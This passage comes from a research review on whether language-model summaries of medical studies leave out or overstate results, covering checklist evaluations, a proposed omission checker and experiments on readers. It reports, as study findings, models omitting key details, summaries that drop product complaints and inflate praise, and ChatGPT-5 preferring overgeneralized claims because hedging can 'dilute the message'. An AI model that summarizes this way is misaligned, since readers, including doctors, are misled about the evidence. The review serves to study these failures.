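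A common mistake was to treat missing information as irrelevant. If researchers did not report whether they had changed their methods during the trial, models often classified the item as not applicable. CONSORT requires authors to report any such changes, and the experts counted the omission as a reporting failure. A model summarizing an observational study could make a similar mistake by treating an outcome with no reported result as one that was never measured.

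The answer format may have made the task harder, because He and colleagues told the models to list only the inadequate and inapplicable items, so any item a model failed to consider counted as adequately reported. The models had a checklist but did not have to give an answer for each item, the requirement that produced most of the improvement in Fox and colleagues' experiment.

*Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors in Evaluating STROBE* (Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) required an answer to every STROBE checklist item for each of 17 observational studies of rheumatic diseases. ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed perfectly with the human reviewers on basic items such as the study's objectives and a summary of its key results. But Gemini and the most senior reviewer agreed less often than chance would predict on whether the studies' authors had explained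 how they handled patients lost to follow-up.

Bilgin and colleagues think the models marked information as missing when the text did not state it explicitly, even though an experienced reader could infer it from a table or flowchart. That would be a false alarm, the opposite of the usual problem in the CONSORT study. The articles came from journals that require the STROBE checklist, so there were probably few real omissions to find. The overall agreement of 85% therefore mostly shows that the models can recognize information that is present.

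### A checker for results tables

Summaries of results tables should be easier to check than clinical notes, because a results table already lists the facts, while a consultation first has to be turned into a list. The GLP-1 study also has only seven outcomes and a summary of about 100 words, while Fox and colleagues' pipeline checked about 38 facts against a much longer note. RWESummary's p-value rule therefore gives the jurors a task closer to the repaired version than to the open question "is anything missing?"

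But each juror still has to find the relevant rows itself and give one answer for the whole summary. Neither is necessary. A checker could divide the work differently:

1. Ordinary code reads the table and selects the required outcomes. These could be all outcomes with a p-value of 0.05 or lower, or all those the researchers planned to report.
2. For each required outcome, a language model receives its name and the summary. It copies the sentence that reports the result or answers "absent".
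3. Code confirms that the copied sentence really appears in the summary.
4. If any required outcome is absent, the checker flags the summary and names the outcome.

The code would apply the p-value rule the same way every time, and the model would only have to recognize text that is present, which current judges do well. If all four outcomes of the heart drug study were required, the checker should report that fractures were missing from the first summary and that stroke and falls were missing from the summary that kept only significant results.

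The model is necessary because a keyword search would make obvious mistakes. If a summary of the GLP-1 study began "Among adults with asthma, COPD or bronchiectasis", the search would find the names of three outcomes before the summary had reported any results. It would also miss fractures if the summary called them "broken bones". Even a model could confuse admissions for bronchiectasis with admissions for a sudden worsening of bronchiectasis, which are separate rows in the table.

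The rule would also have to specify how to treat general statements. "None of the seven outcomes differed significantly" covers gout in a sense, but doesn't name it or give its estimate. If the rule requires each estimate with its interval, code can search for the numbers and reject such a sentence.

False alarms would increase with the number of outcomes. If the model wrongly answers "absent" 1% of the time, independently for each outcome, it would wrongly flag about 7% of complete summaries with seven required outcomes, 32% with 38, and 98% with the 414 in the UK Biobank study. For large studies, the code would have to select fewer outcomes or a second check would have to confirm each absence.

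Researchers could easily test the checker by deleting the sentence about one outcome from complete summaries and counting how often it flagged the omission. They could also give these summaries to RWESummary's jury, since Mukerji and colleagues have not reported such a test. Some of the summaries should still name the outcome elsewhere, because clinical notes that kept part of a deleted fact were harder to judge.

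Even a checker that made no mistakes at these steps would miss an outcome that someone had removed from the table or that the analysts had never tested. With a p-value rule, it would not require a summary to include the non-significant fracture result from the smaller version of the heart drug study. It would also accept a result that the summary mentioned but described wrongly. For example, the summary that said the new drug "prevented stroke" would fail only because it left out falls, so adding falls would make it pass.

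If the source is a finished article, the checker would also need a model to extract the results, and the list would omit any result the model missed. Fox and colleagues' extraction step recovered 646 of 650 facts that human authors had listed for invented consultations. Extracting results from research articles may be harder, since some contain hundreds of estimates.

The evidence certificates that Fan and colleagues use in ProCARE start from a claim in the report and link it to a validated result, the code that produced it, the study specification and the underlying data. A second test checks whether the wording suits the evidence, so a descriptive analysis cannot support a causal claim without further assumptions and validation. The system removes claims that fail or rewrites them as limitations.

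Fan and colleagues measure what share of a report's claims the evidence supports, so a report with only one claim, if well supported, could score 100% while omitting every other result. But ProCARE already requires each analysis to list all its result files, so the outcome checker could take each result from those files and look for it in the report. For the summary that claimed the new heart drug "prevented stroke", the certificate should reject "prevented", and the checker should report that falls are missing.

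## Experiments on people who read distorted summaries

A missing or overstated result does harm only if it changes what a reader believes or does. Researchers have tested for such changes by randomly assigning people to read different versions of the same text and comparing their conclusions. Most of these experiments varied the wording or added a false detail, and hardly any just removed a result.

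### Spin in cancer abstracts and health news

In the SPIIN trial (Boutron et al., 2014), researchers who ran cancer trials read abstracts of trials with non-significant primary outcomes. One group read versions with spin and the other read versions without it. According to the review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, readers of the spin versions rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 (0.07 to 1.35).

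The spin did not simply fool them. They also rated the trials 0.59 points lower for rigour, and they were 0.77 points more interested in reading the full article. Someone who reads on may find the missing results, but an automated study has no full article to turn to. (The review prints the interval for rigour as −1.13 to 0.05, which includes zero and so contradicts its own p-value of 0.034. The lower limit is 0.54 from the estimate, so the upper limit should be −0.05. A lost minus sign has probably made a significant result look non-significant.)

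SPIIN partly tested omission, because some neutral versions restored results that the spin versions left out, as in the breast cancer example. But the abstracts described randomized trials, and the readers knew more about research than most doctors do.

Patients reacted more strongly in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019), which recruited 900 patients and caregivers from an American online community. The researchers rewrote 30 real news stories about drug studies to remove the spin. Each participant read the original or the rewritten version of one story and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

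| Study in the news story | Rating with spin | Rating without spin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial without randomization | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomized trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These differences are two to three times as large as in SPIIN. Boutron and colleagues suggest this is because trialists are better at interpreting research, and because abstracts contain less spin and more data than news stories. The choice of stories probably also contributed, because when several covered the same study, the researchers picked the one with the most spin. An ordinary story might mislead readers less. The 900 participants were mostly women over 50 and made up about 1% of the people invited. Other readers might react differently, although this does not bias the comparison between versions.

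When the researchers rewrote the stories to remove the spin, they also added cautions to all of them. The standard caution for early trials was that fewer than 10% of drugs tested in preliminary clinical studies are approved. That gives readers a good reason to give a lower rating, however neutral the rest of the story is. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of exaggerated wording and missing limitations, and it cannot separate the two.

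Boutron and colleagues planned a fourth trial, on news about observational studies of drugs, but dropped it because they could not find suitable stories.

### Results on either side of 0.05

McShane and Gal (2016), in *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, varied the p-value instead of the wording. They surveyed researchers in many fields, including some who had published in leading medical and economics journals. The researchers read about a study with a p-value either above or below 0.05, then answered questions about it.

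McShane and Gal asked researchers some questions that were purely about the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients in group A lived for eight months on average and patients in group B for seven. Group A lived longer in this study whether the p-value is 0.01 or 0.30, because the p-value matters only for conclusions about other patients. Yet the researchers' answers to such questions depended on whether the p-value was below 0.05, according to passages quoted in Faculty of Language's *A weapon of math destruction* (2017), a blog post by a linguist. Their answers also depended on this threshold when they judged how likely something was. The effect was smaller, but still present, when they made a hypothetical choice.

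Undergraduates without statistical training were less likely to make these errors. Training seems to have taught the researchers to check the threshold first and stop there if a result fell short. *Some natural solutions to the p-value communication problem* (2017), a post on Gelman's blog, argues that the misconception comes from people using significance tests to avoid dealing with real uncertainty and has nothing to do with the technical definition of a p-value. In that view, teaching the definition better would not help much.

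If clinicians read in the same way, a doctor who reads that strokes "did not differ significantly" in the heart drug study may disregard the 30% lower odds as completely as if the summary had omitted the result. The GLP-1 summary could lead readers to make the same mistake about bronchiectasis, because it gives seven p-values and no odds ratios. Adding the estimate should help, but probably not entirely, since McShane and Gal's participants misjudged data they could see. Those participants read descriptions of single comparisons, though, and a summary with several outcomes might lead people to weigh the results against each other.

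### A false detail in an AI-written summary

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) studied omissions by models and, separately, the effect of false statements on readers, so the figures for one are weak evidence about the other.

For the omissions, the researchers had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarize two 25-second animated videos in which a car hits a pedestrian. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention the collision, and on average they left out 51.6% of the central details. *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (SmarterArticles, 2026) points out that the prompt asked for at least 300 words, so lack of space was not the reason. But two short videos are a narrow test, and describing a video is a different task from summarizing a table of results.

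The main analysis of the experiment on readers included 328 American adults. Each watched one of the videos, in which the car approached either a stop sign or a yield sign. One to two days later, they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, and then took a test on the video. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. Of those who had read the accurate summary, 83.6% remembered the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who had read the misleading one.

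The researchers edited the wrong sign into the summaries themselves, so the experiment shows how readers respond to a plausible error, whatever its origin. It did not test omission, because no group read a summary that left out the sign.

A simple model suggests what such a group might have done. Assume that a fraction m of readers adopt whatever the summary says, and that the others rely on their own memory and are right with probability a. Then:

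- After an accurate summary, m + (1 − m)a = 0.836.
- After a misleading summary, (1 − m)a = 0.448.

Subtracting gives m = 0.388, and therefore a = 0.448 / 0.612 = 0.73. About 39% of readers would have followed the summary, and about 73% of readers told nothing about the sign would have been right. By this estimate, the false detail reduced accuracy much more than an omission would have. The model assumes that true and false summaries are equally persuasive, which may be wrong.

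The summaries did omit one other detail on the test, the time of day. Khusainov (2026) notes in *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*, a Russian news report, that 96.6% of participants still remembered correctly that it was daytime. The omission was harmless here because they had seen the video. A doctor who has read only the summary of a study has no memory of the results, so the experiment is probably more relevant to a doctor who already knows a study and then reads a faulty summary of it.

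Sim and colleagues also told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. After a misleading summary, 46.3% of those told about the AI remembered the sign, compared with 43.4% of the others. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reported that knowing about the AI "offered zero cognitive defense". The data cannot establish that, because if the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the effect of being told about the AI runs from roughly 12 percentage points worse recall to 18 points better. Lazarus and colleagues often found the same error in abstracts, but Khusainov avoided it.

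### Complaints that disappear from product reviews

An experiment at the University of California San Diego came closer to testing omission, though it was about shopping. Participants read either customers' original product reviews or language models' summaries of them. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes a summary that calls a headlamp bright, versatile and perfect for camping, but omits the reviewer's complaints about a stiff headband and an awkward charging port. The summary also omits that the reviewer took off two stars.

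According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, participants said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases after reading a positive summary and in 52.3% after reading the original review. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes this as customers being "32% more likely" to buy. The difference is about 31 percentage points, which means participants were 60% more likely to say they would buy after reading the summary.

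These distortions came from the models themselves, unlike the wrong road sign. Like the heart drug summary that left out fractures, the headlamp summary kept the benefits and dropped a drawback. But it also strengthened the praise, so it is unclear how much of the 31 points came from the missing complaints. People may also be more careful when choosing a drug than when saying whether they would buy a headlamp.

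### Broad claims from narrow studies

Peters and Chin-Yee counted how often models turn a result about particular patients into a general claim, known as a generic. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how readers interpret generics such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events".

The participants were 192 laypeople with at most a bachelor's degree and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mainly in psychology and biomedicine. The researchers also collected 50 sets of answers each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Everyone rated 18 one-sentence research conclusions on five-point scales. Each conclusion was worded as a generic statement, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests".

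Across all groups, including the models, ratings of how broadly a claim applied were 0.36 points lower for past-tense versions than for generics, and 0.30 points lower for hedged versions. The past tense raised credibility slightly (by 0.05), while hedges lowered it by 0.14. Changing "lowers the risk" to "lowered the risk" is therefore an easy improvement, although the effect on any one reader is modest.

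Readers differed more by background. Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points less broadly applicable than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points less. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points more broadly applicable than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points more. A scientist checking a model's summary for patients may therefore approve a sentence because she reads it more narrowly than the patients will.

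Peters and colleagues also asked human participants and ChatGPT-5 which wording would best report a significant, medium-sized effect. Among the humans, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the generic wording, while ChatGPT-5 chose the generic wording 52% of the time. Its explanations included the claim that hedging can "dilute the message".

The experiment used single sentences with no information about the studies behind them, and it included no questions about causes. It therefore does not show whether readers of an observational study are less likely to infer a cause from "was associated with a lower risk" than from "lowered the risk".

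### Why good ratings do not show that a summary is complete

Cochrane publishes a plain-language summary with each review. Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) compared 18 of these with summaries that ChatGPT-4o wrote from the reviews' abstracts (*ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*). Eleven laypeople and two members of a Cochrane editorial group, both co-authors of the paper, rated the summaries without knowing which ones ChatGPT-4o had written.

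| Question | ChatGPT-4o | Human |
|---|---|---|
| How well informed do you feel? (median, 1 to 10) | 9 | 8 |
| How easy is it to read? (median, 1 to 10) | 10 | 8 |
| Is the level of detail right? (median, 1 to 10) | 9 | 8 |
| Good enough to submit with the review? | 64% | 36% |
| Does it summarize the results sufficiently? (Cochrane members only) | 94% | 61% |

The study was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether one option is at most slightly worse than another. ChatGPT-4o's summaries passed and were easier to read. But only the last question concerns the results, and the paper does not report that the two Cochrane members compared the summaries with the reviews. If they did not, they could judge only whether the results looked sufficient.

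If the same questionnaire were used for the heart drug summary that mentions admissions, strokes and falls but not fractures, a layperson might well give it a 9 for information and a 10 for readability, because it is short, clear and has no obvious gaps. Adding the odds ratio for fractures would make the summary more complete but harder to read, so these ratings can reward an omission. Assessors did call ChatGPT-4o's summaries too superficial in about a quarter of their ratings, but readers who sense that a summary lacks detail still can't tell which result is missing if they have never seen it.

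Ágústsdóttir and colleagues found that several of their early prompts led ChatGPT to leave out content or change its meaning, and they revised the prompt until its output seemed complete. But they did not count missing results in the trial.

A trial at the University Hospital of Split, in Croatia, randomly assigned 133 patients with non-metastatic breast cancer to read either Cochrane's Croatian summaries or versions by ChatGPT-4o. The summaries covered exercise during treatment and psychological support. The main outcome was how strongly patients intended to follow the advice, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured comprehension, trust, clarity and confidence in the decision.

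None of these outcomes differed significantly overall. Because this does not prove equality, the researchers also ran equivalence tests, which supported equivalence for every outcome except confidence. They added these tests after the trial, so the results are weaker evidence than those of planned tests. The effects on comprehension, intention and confidence also varied between the two topics, which an overall average can hide.

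Even perfect equivalence between the groups would not show that ChatGPT-4o's summary was complete. A comprehension question can reveal a missing result only if it covers that result, and patients' intentions are an even less direct guide. Suppose only one summary mentioned that an exercise programme sometimes causes joint pain. Both groups might be equally keen to exercise, but only one would know about the risk. If the human summary left out the risk too, neither group would know about it, and comparing them could not reveal the omission.

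Readers' own accounts of whether a summary influenced them are also unreliable. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. They mostly said they were sceptical of the summaries and ranked them as less influential than the reviews. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it so. Doctors who say they only glance at a summary may therefore still be following it.

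Model-written summaries can still help readers learn. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that people who read AI summaries of historical events did better on knowledge tests than people who read blog posts by experts or Wikipedia articles. A clear summary can teach more than a fuller text that readers struggle with, but whether the clarity justifies the lost detail in a medical study depends on what the summary leaves out.

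### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave doctors a model's summary of an observational study and removed a significant outcome for some of them at random. A doctor who reads only the summary can't know about an outcome it omits, but how the omission would affect her is uncertain. If the summary left out a difference in fractures, for example, she might assume there was no difference, notice that fractures weren't mentioned, or open the full table of results. Only the first would make the omission as dangerous as a false statement.

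An experiment could start from real summaries in which a model left out a significant outcome. This would avoid the main limitation of the road-sign experiment, which was that researchers had planted the error. For each study, the researchers would write the versions below, shown for the heart drug study.

| Version | What doctors read |
|---|---|
| Complete | All four outcomes, with estimates and intervals |
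| Omission | The same text without fractures |
| Omission with table | The same text without fractures, with the full results table underneath |
| Overstatement | All four outcomes, but with the claim that the drug "prevented stroke" |

The researchers should replace the sentence about fractures with a neutral one, perhaps about the patients' ages, so that the versions are the same length. They would need about ten studies, as Boutron and colleagues used for each of their trials, because one study might be unusual. They should also conceal the drugs' names, so that doctors do not rely on what they already know or leave with a false belief about a real drug.

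The main question would be which drug the doctor would choose for a patient with osteoporosis. The researchers should ask this first, because asking about fractures would reveal that they matter. They should then ask whether the study found more fractures, fewer, or about the same number, or whether the summary did not say. A doctor who answers "about the same number" after reading the version with the omission has wrongly taken the missing result to mean that the study found no difference in fractures.

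The experiment would not have to be large. If 60% of doctors who read the complete summary would choose the older drug, compared with 40% of those who read the version without fractures, about 95 doctors per version would give an 80% chance of a significant difference. If the figures were 50% and 40%, the researchers would need about 385 per version. Both sample sizes should be slightly larger because doctors who read about the same study may answer alike.

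The same design could test the completeness criterion. In the smaller version of the heart drug study, the p-value rule allows a summary to leave out the fracture result. One group of doctors would read nothing about fractures, a second would read that fractures "did not differ significantly", and a third would read the estimate and its interval. McShane and Gal's findings suggest that the second group would be about as likely as the first to choose the new drug for a patient with osteoporosis. If the second group were more likely to choose it, reporting only that the difference was not significant would be worse than omitting the result, and a criterion that required every outcome would also have to require each one's estimate.
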